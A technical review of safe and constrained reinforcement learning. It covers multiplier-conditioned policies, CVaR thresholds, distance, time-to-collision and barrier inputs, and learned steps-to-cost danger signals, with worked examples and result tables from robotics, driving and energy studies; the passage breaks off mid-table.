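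A designer might try to produce this behaviour with a weighted reward of 1 per step in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to R0 every other step. It then spends only half of its time in R1 and R2 together, but the task requires two thirds. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent does best by staying forever in the place with that weight. The right policy maximizes the reward only if both weights equal 1, in which case every other policy does too.

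The warehouse junction has the same difficulty under a limit on average cost, because no fixed λ in the reward r − λc makes the best mixture of exits uniquely optimal.

This happens whenever a constrained problem can only be solved by randomizing. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy maximizes the weighted reward. If a randomized policy also maximizes it, the two tie, and the learner can't use the weights to choose between them. The right weights still give the correct value of the best achievable reward. In the example, weights of 1 correctly imply that the agent can spend a third of its time in R0, but they don't identify a policy that does so.

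### Training for many multipliers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train one network for many multiplier values. The training algorithm draws a state and a set of multipliers, keeps the multipliers fixed, and gives the agent the reward

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(r_i(s,a) - c_i\big).$$

Here r₀ is the main reward, and the long-run average of each r_i must be at least c_i. For a safety cost, the bracketed term becomes the allowance per step minus the cost. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the network to learn a policy π(a|s,λ).

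In deployment the multipliers start at zero. The agent acts for a block of T₀ steps, and then each multiplier changes according to how well the agent met the requirement in that block:

$$\lambda_{i,k+1} = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_{i,k} - \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t \text{ in block } k}\big(r_i(s_t,a_t) - c_i\big)\Big).$$

The network's weights no longer change, but its behaviour does, because the multipliers are among its inputs.

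In the three-place example, let the step size η be 0.6. A block without any visit to R1 raises λ₁ by 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. If the agent spends half of the block in R1, λ₁ falls by 0.1, and if it spends the whole block there, λ₁ falls by 0.4. Suppose the multipliers have reached 0.85 and 0.75. Ignoring the few steps the agent needs to travel between places, the next blocks are:

| Block | λ₁ | λ₂ | Best behaviour at these values |
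|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Alternate between R0 and R1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Alternate between R0 and R2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Alternate between R0 and R1 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 | Stay in R2 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.65 | Stay in R1 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Alternate between R0 and R2 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Same as block 1 |

Over the six blocks of the cycle, the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place, although no single block meets both requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw the same pattern in a run of 1,000 ten-step blocks. The probability of staying in R1 jumped between 0 and 1, but the agent still spent an average of a third of its time there.

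The agent doesn't plan for these switches, because the multipliers never changed within a training episode. It learns only what is best for the current multipliers, whereas an agent whose state includes the remaining budget can learn to save some of it for later.

Ordinary multiplier training also cycles on this problem, but the agent has to relearn its behaviour at every switch. In one such run, λ₁ rose above 1 at about block 382,000, but the policy didn't respond until about block 390,000, and both the multiplier and the shortfall kept growing in between. The network that takes multipliers as inputs switched within the same block, though the two delays aren't directly comparable because the multiplier's step size was 200 times smaller in the ordinary run.

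The designer could also stop training and average all the policies from the cycle. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this means averaging the policies' action probabilities rather than their network weights, so the designer might have to store every network.

### What the multiplier method guarantees

The main theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement, that rewards are bounded, and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run averages. It also assumes that the policy is optimal for every multiplier it receives, which a trained network only approximates. Under these conditions, the long-run average of each r_i is at least c_i with probability one. The expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds the size of r_i − c_i. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the gap is at most 0.005 per step.

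"With probability one" refers here to an average over an unlimited time, so this is much weaker than an almost-sure constraint on each episode. The update rule shows how much weaker. Since the multiplier starts at zero and the cut-off at zero can only raise it, the total shortfall after K blocks satisfies

$$\sum_t \big(c_i - r_i(s_t,a_t)\big) \le \frac{T_0\,\lambda_{i,K}}{\eta}.$$

If η = 0.01, T₀ = 1 and the multiplier is 5, the agent may be up to 500 steps behind on its visits to a region. That shortfall is 0.25 percentage points of its time over 200,000 steps, but 50 percentage points over 1,000 steps. A smaller η brings the reward closer to the best possible but lets larger shortfalls build up before the agent reacts.

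The multiplier's initial value also affects safety. If λ starts at 0, the agent ignores the safety cost until it has exceeded its allowance, which may be too late in a short episode. A designer could start with a higher λ, but the agent would then earn somewhat less reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method on a square area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The requirements took up only half of the agent's time and there was no main reward, so the test supports the claim about meeting requirements but doesn't test near-optimality.

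### Several agents with a shared limit

If several agents share a limit, they can coordinate by agreeing on the multipliers, without exchanging their full states. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) used this to divide zones among patrolling robots. A zone counts as covered when at least one robot is in it. The robots train together with common multipliers, and afterwards each acts on its own position and its own copy of the multipliers.

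Robots exchange records of which zones were occupied at each step to keep the copies similar. A robot that has marked a zone as empty corrects its record when it receives one from a robot that was there. In a connected network, the number of exchanges needed for this information to reach every robot is at most the number of links between the two most distant robots.

In a simulation, two robots had to cover each of four zones 30% of the time. These requirements add up to 120%, so one robot couldn't meet them alone. The two robots met all four in the long run, even though they were close enough to communicate only 30% of the time. The accompanying theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a connected network and, for two robots, requirements that add up to at most 100%.

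*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies buildings with batteries and solar panels that share an electricity grid. The buildings' average consumption has to stay below 27% of peak demand. Each building compares its own consumption with an equal share of the limit, updates its multiplier, and then moves it slightly towards the average of its neighbours' multipliers. A second multiplier, which the building doesn't share, makes it eventually meet its own demand.

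In a test with seven buildings, two of which had double the normal demand, the group met both the grid limit and the demand only when neighbours exchanged multipliers. Without the exchange, the buildings stayed within the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. The two large buildings needed more than an equal share, so their multipliers rose to the maximum of 15. With the exchange, the group's energy cost over 10 runs was within 0.1% of that of a central controller with a single multiplier and full information about total consumption.

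Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained 414 agents with fixed pairs of multipliers. Only seven pairs kept consumption within the limit without a growing backlog. This suggests that good weights are hard to find in this problem, whereas in the three-place example none exist.

Training took 27 minutes in total because all buildings of the same type use the same policy. The researchers ran the system with up to 1,000 buildings. The method scales this well because one building's actions don't affect another's state, which isn't true of robots that can block or hit each other. The limit also applies to average consumption, so the grid could still be overloaded for an hour.

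### Limits on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, meaning the worst 5% at a confidence level α of 0.95. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott compared a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability and a certain cost of 0.5. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 2 for the gamble and 0.5 for the certain cost. Value at risk, the cost at the chosen quantile, favours the gamble because it is 0 for the gamble and 0.5 for the certain cost. It does not count how high costs are in the worse half of outcomes.

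To optimize CVaR, one can write it as a minimum over a threshold ν:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The minimum occurs at the value at risk. For the gamble, ν = 0 gives 0 + 2 × (0.5 × 2) = 2.

Once ν is fixed, the agent has to minimize the expected excess over ν. This excess isn't a sum of separate costs for each step, because the effect of each cost depends on the episode's total. A cost of 3, for example, counts in full if the total has already reached ν, and not at all if the total stays below ν. Averaging over histories makes blind policies sufficient under an average limit, but it doesn't work here.

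In the warehouse junction example, suppose the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.5 must not exceed 9. The worst half of the trips go through the expensive aisle and cost 9 with the long exit or 14 with the short one. A blind policy must therefore always take the long exit, and it earns an average reward of 5. A policy that receives the accumulated cost can take the short exit after the cheap aisle, where the total cost is only 8, and it earns an average reward of 7.5.

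Bäuerle and Ott proved that the agent needs only one extra number, the threshold that remains, along with the step number if the horizon is finite. Let s be the current threshold, c the cost of the next step, β the discount factor and C′ the total cost after that step. Then

$$\max(c + \beta C' - s,\ 0) = \beta\,\max\Big(C' - \frac{s-c}{\beta},\ 0\Big).$$

After one step, the agent faces the same problem with threshold s′ = (s − c)/β. This is the update rule for the remaining budget, except that the starting value comes from an optimization. One solves the problem for each possible starting threshold and picks the one with the lowest CVaR. This search can be slow because each candidate requires solving a whole MDP and the function to minimize is generally not convex.

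Costs below the threshold don't count, so a CVaR objective can leave the agent indifferent to avoidable harm. In a two-step example by Bäuerle and Ott, bad luck leads to a discounted cost of 0.4 in half of the episodes. In the other half, the agent can finish at no cost or incur a pointless discounted cost of 0.2. The CVaR for the worst half is 0.4 with either choice. If the pointless action also earned some reward, an agent with a CVaR limit would take it.

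Bäuerle and Ott also calculated the best bets in a casino game with five rounds, an 80% chance of winning each round and a starting capital of 5. At a risk level of α = 0.123, the player should stake everything every time, and at α = 0.975 the player should never bet. At α = 0.8145, the best policy left the player with an average of 6.50 in the worst 18.55% of 100,000 simulated games, compared with 0 for staking everything. The game illustrates the effect of the risk level but not the benefit of the added variable, because the player's capital and the round number already determine the accumulated cost.

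### Learning the threshold

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, turned this construction into a learning algorithm for tasks with a limit on CVaR. (Their text describes CVaR as the average of the worst α share, but their formula averages the worst 1 − α.) The agent receives the original state and the remaining threshold s, which starts each episode at the current ν. An episode that ends with s below zero brings a final penalty of

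$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\max(-s,\,0).$$

In one version of the algorithm, ν changes after every episode. If the remaining threshold is zero or below when the episode ends, ν rises by ζλα/(1 − α), where ζ is a step size and λ is the multiplier. Otherwise, ν falls by ζλ. At α = 0.95, the upward step is 19 times the downward one, so ν settles where about one episode in 20 has a cost above ν. The algorithm adjusts λ as usual, but uses the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

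The algorithm updates the value estimates fastest, then ν, then the policy, and the multiplier slowest, so the slower ones stay nearly constant while each faster one adjusts. Chow and colleagues proved that the policy converges to a local optimum. Their proof assumes finitely many states, a fixed upper bound on episode length and a linear model of the value function, so it doesn't cover deep networks. They also give a simpler algorithm that learns from batches of whole episodes, but its policy doesn't receive s. At the junction, a policy that doesn't receive s could earn at most 5 under the CVaR limit.

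Accumulated reward often doesn't need to be an input. Moghimi and Ávila Pires leave it out because their objective is linear in reward, so past reward only adds a constant. Past cost matters because it enters the objective through a nonlinear function. They also adjust a multiplier during training but don't give it to the agent.

The agent can also receive its position in the distribution of costs. In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) condition the policy on the quantile level of the accumulated cost. They use an estimate of the cost distribution to split the cost limit for the whole episode into limits on individual states, which they enforce with Lagrange multipliers. A quantile is a convenient network input because it has the same range in every task. But the distribution changes with the policy, so the same accumulated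 cost can correspond to a different quantile later in training.

### Interpreting the added variable

Sootla and colleagues objected that neither a multiplier nor a CVaR threshold is an intuitive sign of danger during an episode, but this is only partly right for the multiplier. Until it reaches zero, the multiplier equals the accumulated shortfall times η/T₀, so it records past cost on an unusual scale. Updating it at every step, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues did in their four-region test, also removes the delay within blocks. A robot that works indefinitely has no total budget, so it can't track how much of one remains.

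The value is still hard for a person to interpret. The cut-off at zero discards some of the credit for past good behaviour, and the scale depends on the step size. In the grid experiment, the multipliers settled at 1.49 with exchange between neighbours and at 2.11 under central control, yet consumption was almost identical. An engineer who saw only the multiplier couldn't have known how close the buildings were to their limit. The trend is more informative, because a multiplier that keeps rising indicates that the agent isn't meeting the limit and perhaps can't.

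The objection is stronger for the CVaR threshold. An agent whose remaining budget is below zero has broken its limit, but a remaining threshold below zero means only that this episode is among the high-cost ones. At α = 0.95, about one episode in 20 should end that way even if the agent meets its limit. The number is still useful to the agent, because below zero every further unit of cost counts in full.

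## Adding distance and time to a known hazard

A remaining budget or a multiplier changes only after the agent has incurred cost. If the designer knows where a hazard is and how it moves, they can calculate a danger signal from positions and speeds. This signal can change before any harm occurs, and the agent needs no accidents to learn it. However, the formula always contains assumptions about what will happen next.

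### Signed distance

For an agent at position p with a body of radius r, the signed distance to an obstacle is

$$d(p) = \min_{b}\lVert p-b\rVert - r,$$

where b ranges over the points on the obstacle's surface. It is positive when the agent is clear and zero when it touches. *ClearNav* (2026), a method for flying quadrotors, counts a negative value as a crash. Without r, a drone with a radius of 20 cm would appear 20 cm safer than it is.

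The agent can determine which way to move from the gradient of the distance, but not from the distance alone. The gradient is a unit vector that points directly away from the nearest surface. It can change abruptly midway between two walls, where the nearest surface switches from one side to the other.

Differences between large distances rarely matter, so a designer can clip the distance at, for example, 5 m and divide by 5. The designer can also use the inverse, 1/(d + ε), with a small ε to avoid division by zero. *ClearNav* applies this inverse to every pixel of a depth image and then shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each cell. If a cell contains a pole at 1 m and a wall at 10 m, the inverses are about 1 and 0.1, so the cell keeps the pole's value. Keeping the largest raw depth would keep the wall's value instead.

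### Time to collision

Time to collision also takes speed into account. For one car following another with gap d and closing speed Δv, *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{TTC} = \begin{cases} d/\Delta v & \text{if } \Delta v > 0,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Time to collision is infinite when no collision is in prospect, and a network can't take an infinite input. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, clips the time to 10 s and divides it by 10 before passing it to the policy, and uses a value of 1 if no collision is in prospect. *Probabilistic Prediction of Vehicle Semantic Intention and Motion* (2018), which forecasts how other drivers will move, uses the inverse, Δv/d. The inverse passes smoothly through zero when the gap stops closing and becomes negative when the gap opens. It grows without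 limit as the gap shrinks, so large values need to be capped.

Suppose a car at 30 m/s follows one at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. The time to collision is 30/10 = 3 s. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower doesn't react, the cars meet when

$$30 = 10t + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6\,t^2,$$

which gives t ≈ 1.9 s. The same calculation for other situations shows how much the signal can hide:

| Gap | Follower, leader speed | Time to collision | Clipped input | Inverse input | Time if leader brakes |
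|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30, 20 m/s | 3 s | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.9 s |
| 3 m | 21, 20 m/s | 3 s | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.8 s |
| 3 m | 20, 20 m/s | infinite | 1 | 0 | 1.0 s |
| 30 m | 20, 25 m/s | infinite | 1 | −0.17 | 4.1 s |

The clipped input is the same for a car tailgating at 3 m and for one that is falling further behind. Neither encoding separates the first two rows. A designer should therefore keep the gap and the speeds as inputs and add the time to collision beside them. The time to collision adds no information, since it can be computed from the other inputs, but with it the network may not have to learn a division.

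The 3 s figure assumes constant speeds. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines time to collision for vehicles that don't change their driving state. If the leader holds its speed, the follower in the first row can avoid a crash by braking at 1.7 m/s². If the leader instead brakes to a halt at 6 m/s², the follower must brake at 7.1 m/s² from the first instant. Kumar and colleagues put comfortable braking at around 4 m/s².

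Assuming constant speed can also be too pessimistic or meaningless. Under this assumption, a car waiting at a junction will never reach the crossing, but it will cover 10 m in about 3 s if it accelerates at 2 m/s². In *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021), the learning agents used arrival times based on constant speed, while the hand-written controller they were compared with assumed constant acceleration for its own car.

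When paths cross at an angle, one number isn't enough. *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2022) gives the agent the time until each obstacle's closest approach and the distance at that moment. If an obstacle has position p and velocity v relative to the agent, and neither changes course, these are

$$t^* = -\frac{p\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad d^* = \lVert p + t^* v\rVert.$$

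An obstacle 100 m ahead and 20 m to the side, approaching at 10 m/s parallel to the agent's path, will be closest in 10 s and pass 20 m away. The method orders obstacles by t*, the time to closest approach, so the most urgent one always occupies the same network inputs.

Time to collision need not be an input. Kumar and colleagues use it only in the reward and give the agent the gap and speeds. In the *Markov Potential Game* study, the agents also observe distances and relative speeds, and a car in the main lane may take only actions that leave it more than 3 s from the cars in front and behind.

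### Barrier and reachability values

An agent can be clear of a hazard and still be unable to avoid it. A barrier function h(s) takes this into account. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) defines the safe states as those with h(s) ≥ 0. In discrete time, the usual further requirement is that every safe state offers an action that leads to

$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

An agent that starts in a safe state and always picks such an action never leaves the safe set.

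For the two cars, a suitable h is the gap that would remain after both had braked to a halt:

$$h = d + \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Here v_l and v_f are the speeds of the leader and follower, and b_l and b_f are their maximum braking rates. The formula holds if the leader stops first. When both cars brake at these rates, h stays constant, and when the leader brakes less, h rises. The follower can therefore always keep h from falling by braking fully.

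In the 30 m example, with braking limits of 6 m/s² for the leader and 8 m/s² for the follower, h is 7.1 m. If a damp road lowers the follower's limit to 7 m/s², h is about −1 m. If the follower's limit stays at 8 m/s² but it brakes half a second late, it travels another 15 m and h is −7.9 m. The time to collision is 3 s in every case.

Control engineers have made such a value part of the system's state. *Safety Embedded Control of Nonlinear Systems via Barrier States* (2021) adds a variable that grows without limit near the edge of the safe set, so a controller that keeps it bounded also keeps the system safe. The paper lists a larger model and extra nonlinearity as the disadvantages. To avoid one variable per constraint, *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) combines several margins through

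$$\frac{1}{h} = \sum_i \frac{1}{h_i}.$$

Margins of 1 and 100 combine to 0.99, so the distant hazard has little effect. Two margins of 2 combine to 1, which is stricter than either alone. A value that becomes infinite at the boundary is a poor network input, and a clipped h would be easier to learn from.

A reachability value is the worst violation on the path ahead. Let g(s) be positive inside the hazard and negative outside. If the dynamics are deterministic, the best achievable value satisfies

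$$V^*(s) = \max\Big\{g(s),\ \min_a V^*(s')\Big\}.$$

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) explains that V* is zero or below exactly when some policy can satisfy the constraint at every future step. This sign convention is the reverse of a barrier function's. With g defined as minus the gap between the cars, V* in the example is −7.1 if the leader brakes as hard as it can.

The sign is misleading when outcomes are random. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that the same recursion then gives an expected maximum, which isn't useful for a hard constraint. If the worst value of g is −1 in 99% of episodes and +1 in the rest, the expectation is −0.98, even though 1% of episodes violate the constraint. The survey describes an alternative whose values range from 0 to 1.

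Calculating V* exactly is often impractical. A grid with 50 values for each of six variables has over 15 billion states, so researchers often train a network to approximate V*.

### Why distance helped on the island

In the island experiment by Mani and colleagues, knowing the distance to water helped an agent that already saw the whole map. Both versions of the agent were Deep Q-Networks. The program picked one of the four maps at random for each episode, because the agent could have memorized a sequence of moves on a single map.

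Both versions explored widely at first. The version without the distance soon stopped exploring and stepped back and forth near the start, because it had no action for standing still. The other kept exploring and found the goal.

Mani and colleagues blame the early penalties. An agent that has fallen into the water several times but never reached the goal has no basis for rating any cell highly, so it stays where it is and never collects the experience that would correct its estimates. With the distance as an input, the network can link the penalty to cells one step from water without changing its estimates for other cells. The network still has to find the direction of the water from the image.

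Resetting the agent during training is a known remedy for overreacting to early experience. When Mani and colleagues tried this with a Deep Q-Network, failures rose sharply and performance barely improved.

The gain came from easier learning, but it is less clear whether the input had to be about safety. The experiment didn't test an agent given some other helpful number, such as the distance to the goal. Mani and colleagues also don't state how many runs they made.

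### Tests in robotics and driving

Few recent experiments seem to change only a distance or time input. In one of the closest, *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026), Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to reach a target among ten spheres of equal size. One agent received the coordinates of all ten centres. Another received only four numbers, which gave the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest surface and the gradient of that distance. Both agents had the same reward, a penalty proportional to the distance from the target, and the penalty doubled during a collision.

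They also trained agents with a distance and gradient at four more points along the arm, and repeated the comparison with guidance, an extra reward for moving towards the target while steering away from obstacles. Each figure comes from 100 trials:

| Obstacle inputs | Guidance | Reached target without collision | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of ten centres | No | 35% | 27.9 |
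| Distance and gradient at hand | No | 62% | 6.2 |
| Distance and gradient at hand and four body points | No | 56% | 9.8 |
| Vectors from hand to ten centres | Yes | 64% | 4.1 |
| Distance and gradient at hand | Yes | 75% | 6.8 |
| Distance and gradient at hand and four body points | Yes | 78% | 3.5 |

The four numbers contain less information than the ten centres, because they describe only the nearest obstacle. The jump from 35% to 62% therefore suggests that they made learning easier, as on the island. But the first agent also had to learn to subtract its own position, because it received the centres in room coordinates. With guidance, the centres were given relative to the agent's hand, and the gap was only 64% to 75%. That gap could be chance with 100 trials each, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

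The four body points gave the agent new information, because its other inputs didn't include the joint angles, and a seven-joint arm can hold its hand in one place with its elbow in many different positions. Without guidance, though, the points brought no clear gain. On a real arm with two fixed obstacles, the agents without guidance reached the target safely in 6 of 10 trials with the hand inputs alone and in 7 of 10 with the body points. A single camera supplied the distances, and Ikeshima and colleagues attribute some of the collisions to surfaces hidden behind the obstacles.

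Removing a distance can help. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), a drone had to keep a target in the centre of its view. The policy without the depth to the target earned the highest reward of any version and centred the target best. When the researchers instead removed the drone's measurements of its own motion, survival fell from 97.1% to 4.4%. The target wasn't a hazard, and the researchers warn that depth may matter when the target moves more widely.

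Driving studies usually change several things at once. In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), the agent's state includes risk features based on time to collision and obstacles, but the reward also penalizes risk, so any benefit could come from either. *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025) does test the effect of inputs, and adding images and traffic predictions raised the success rate from 47.6% to 87.8%. Unlike time to collision, however, those inputs add information that isn't a simple function of gap and speed. The benefit of adding only time to collision to a driving agent's state is still largely untested.

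### Obstacles the agent can't observe

Sometimes the designer knows roughly where a hazard will be, but the deployed agent will have no sensor for it. The designer then has to convey that knowledge through the reward. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that reaches past two pillars. The pillars stand in the same places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm. The policy receives only the hand's position and velocity and the target.

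If the reward penalizes only collisions, a path 1 mm from a pillar is as good as one 50 mm away, and a small cost per step favours the shorter path. Hao therefore added a penalty for coming close. With d as the horizontal signed distance to a pillar's surface, each pillar contributes

$$\Phi = \left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}} - \max(d,0)}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } d < d_{\text{safe}},$$

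and nothing otherwise. The margin d_safe is 80 mm and the weight is 1.5, so the hand loses 0.375 per step at 40 mm and 1.5 at the surface. The penalty in Yu and colleagues' method is a difference of potentials, which the agent recovers by moving back. Hao's is a cost for every step spent near a pillar, and it is meant to change which path is best.

Hao trained 30 policies of each kind with a pillar radius of 30 mm and tested them with thicker pillars. For comparison, a conventional planner received the pillars' exact positions and radius. These are the shares of episodes that reached the target without a collision:

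| Pillar radius | With proximity penalty | Without it | Planner that sees pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90% |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 69.3% | 90% |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% | 90% |
| 50 mm | 93.5% | 17.2% | 90% |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% | 90% |

In training, the penalized policies learned to pass 47.9 mm from the pillar's surface on average, and the others 9.6 mm. Neither kind can react to a thicker pillar, so when the radius grows by 25 mm, the penalized policies' average clearance shrinks by the same amount, to 22.9 mm. The planner keeps about 49 mm at every radius. Passing farther from the pillar made the learned path about 19% longer, but it was still less than half as long as the planner's.

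Raising the collision penalty didn't have the same effect. When Hao set it to 25 and 50 times its original value, the success rates with the thickest pillars were 8.8% and 18.0%.

Hao also tested whether adding the pillars' positions to the policy's inputs would make the proximity penalty unnecessary. Twenty policies received each pillar's horizontal offset, its signed distance and the height of its top relative to the hand. Without the proximity penalty, they collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest, compared with 6.5% and 90.4% for policies without these inputs. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hao suggests that the penalty for passing through a pillar, 0.2 per step, was too small to make a detour worthwhile, but didn't test this. With both the inputs and the proximity penalty, the collision rate at the largest radius was at most 1.2%,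 compared with 5.3% with the proximity penalty alone.

These collision rates depend on an unusual simulation in which the hand can pass through a pillar and still reach the target. The simulation also ignores contact between the pillars and the rest of the arm. Hao chose this setup because policies without the proximity penalty failed to learn when a collision ended the episode. The method also relies on a fixed layout, which the policy can learn during training. If the pillars moved between episodes, a policy without sensors for them would have no information about where to leave room.

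## Learning a danger signal from experience

Distance and time to collision require a hazard with a measurable position. For a robot hand that might drop a pen, there is no obvious formula for how close the pen is to falling. The agent can still learn a danger signal from its own accidents, as long as a cost or the end of the episode marks them. Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), a method from Mani and colleagues, trains a steps-to-cost model on the agent's past episodes and adds the model's output to the state.

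### Labelling an episode

When an episode ends, the algorithm labels each visited state with the number of steps until the next unsafe one. It counts only up to a safety horizon H_s, and if no unsafe state follows, the label is H_s. The horizon is much shorter than an episode. Mani and colleagues assume that an agent can stay safe if it knows about near-term danger.

The algorithm then groups the labels into bins, so that the model has fewer numbers to output. Mani and colleagues used bins of four steps, with a horizon of 80 steps in Safety Gym and 40 in their other tasks. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, applied the method to recorded traffic and give the labelling procedure as code. For a label δ and a bin width b, the bin number is

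$$\min\big(\lfloor \delta/b \rfloor,\ \lfloor H_s/b \rfloor - 1\big).$$

Suppose the warehouse robot drives onto the wet patch at step 9 and reaches its shelf at step 11. With a horizon of 8 and bins of two steps, the labels are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to cost | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
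| Bin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Step 0 is nine steps from the patch, so the horizon caps its label at 8. Bin 3 contains both states six or seven steps from an accident and states that were not followed by an accident.

### Training the model

The steps-to-cost model is a classifier that takes a state s and outputs a probability for each bin. If y is the bin recorded for s and ν stands for the network's weights, training minimizes the average negative log-likelihood over the stored pairs:

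$$\mathcal{L}(\nu) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\big[\log S^{\nu}_{y}(s)\big].$$

The loss for one state is 0.69 if the model gives the recorded bin a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. When a state occurs many times, the loss is smallest if the output matches the recorded frequencies. For example, if the robot visited a cell beside the wet patch ten times, with six visits in bin 0, one in bin 1 and three in bin 3, the best output is (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.3).

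The policy receives these four numbers along with the original state. If the observation is an image, the algorithm appends them to the features the network extracts from it. The model receives no information that the agent lacks, so any benefit must come from making learning easier.

On-policy algorithms such as CPO normally discard their data after each update. That would leave the classifier with few accidents to learn from, so SRPL keeps labelled states from earlier episodes in a separate buffer. When the buffer is full, SRPL removes the oldest states first. Off-policy algorithms already store past experience, so SRPL adds the labels to their existing buffer.

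### Episodes that end too early

Suppose a time limit stops the robot's episode at step 8, one move before the wet patch. The episode contains no unsafe state, so all nine states get the label 8 and go into bin 3. In the full episode, the state at step 8 was in bin 0. The classifier therefore learns that a robot about to drive onto the patch is as safe as one that never comes near it.

Only states within H_s steps of the cut-off can get a wrong label. With a horizon of 80 steps, these are at most 8% of the states in a 1,000-step episode but up to 80% in a 100-step one. Neither published labelling rule makes an exception for time limits. *DUGM-R* (2026), a robot navigation method that estimates collision risk over a fixed horizon, likewise counts a timeout as safe unless a collision occurs within that horizon.

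A designer could discard the last H_s states of an interrupted episode, or keep them and use only what is known about them, as medical statisticians do with patients who leave a study early. The state at step 5 was at least four steps from an accident, because steps 6, 7 and 8 were safe, so it belongs in bin 2 or 3 and its loss would be −log(S₂ + S₃). The state at step 8 could belong in any bin, so it would contribute nothing to the loss. An episode that ends because the robot has reached its goal needs no correction.

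### Dangers beyond the horizon

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with slow, distant dangers. Their example is a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. Once the agent enters the track, it can no longer avoid that state, but the model represents the entrance as safe because the unsafe state is so many steps away.

In a one-way aisle of 100 cells with a wet patch at the end, a model with a horizon of 40 would give the first 60 cells the same label as a safe place. By the time its output changed, the robot could no longer turn round. Castellano and colleagues' minimum safe budget would be 1 at the entrance, because it counts unavoidable damage at any distance.

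A longer horizon would help here, but it requires more bins or wider ones, and time limits would spoil more labels. On a driving task with two-step bins, Mani and colleagues found that lengthening the horizon improved results up to about 50 steps, beyond which results levelled off or got slightly worse. Narrow bins also did better than wide ones.

The labels also don't show how bad an accident is. A scratch and a serious crash both get the label 0. If the safety cost is different for each, the agent has to learn the difference from the cost.

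### Tests with on-policy algorithms

Mani and colleagues added the signal to four on-policy algorithms: Sauté RL, CPO, TRPO-PID (the PID Lagrangian method) and CRPO, which alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost. The policy and the steps-to-cost model started untrained, and each result is an average over five random seeds.

In the hand task, a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a pen to a target orientation, and dropping the pen is a failure. In the driving task, a car has to get through traffic without collisions. The two Safety Gym tasks ask a robot to reach a goal among hazards, or to press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards and moving objects. For the three algorithms other than Sauté RL, each cell below gives the result without the signal and then with it:

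| Measure | CPO | TRPO-PID | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: return | 4,154 ± 1,798; 7,176 ± 1,392 | 4,809 ± 2,641; 5,963 ± 1,384 | 7,893 ± 2,576; 8,800 ± 985 |
| Hand: failures in training | 6,667 ± 363; 4,797 ± 931 | 6,629 ± 445; 5,311 ± 741 | 5,752 ± 1,146; 4,626 ± 447 |
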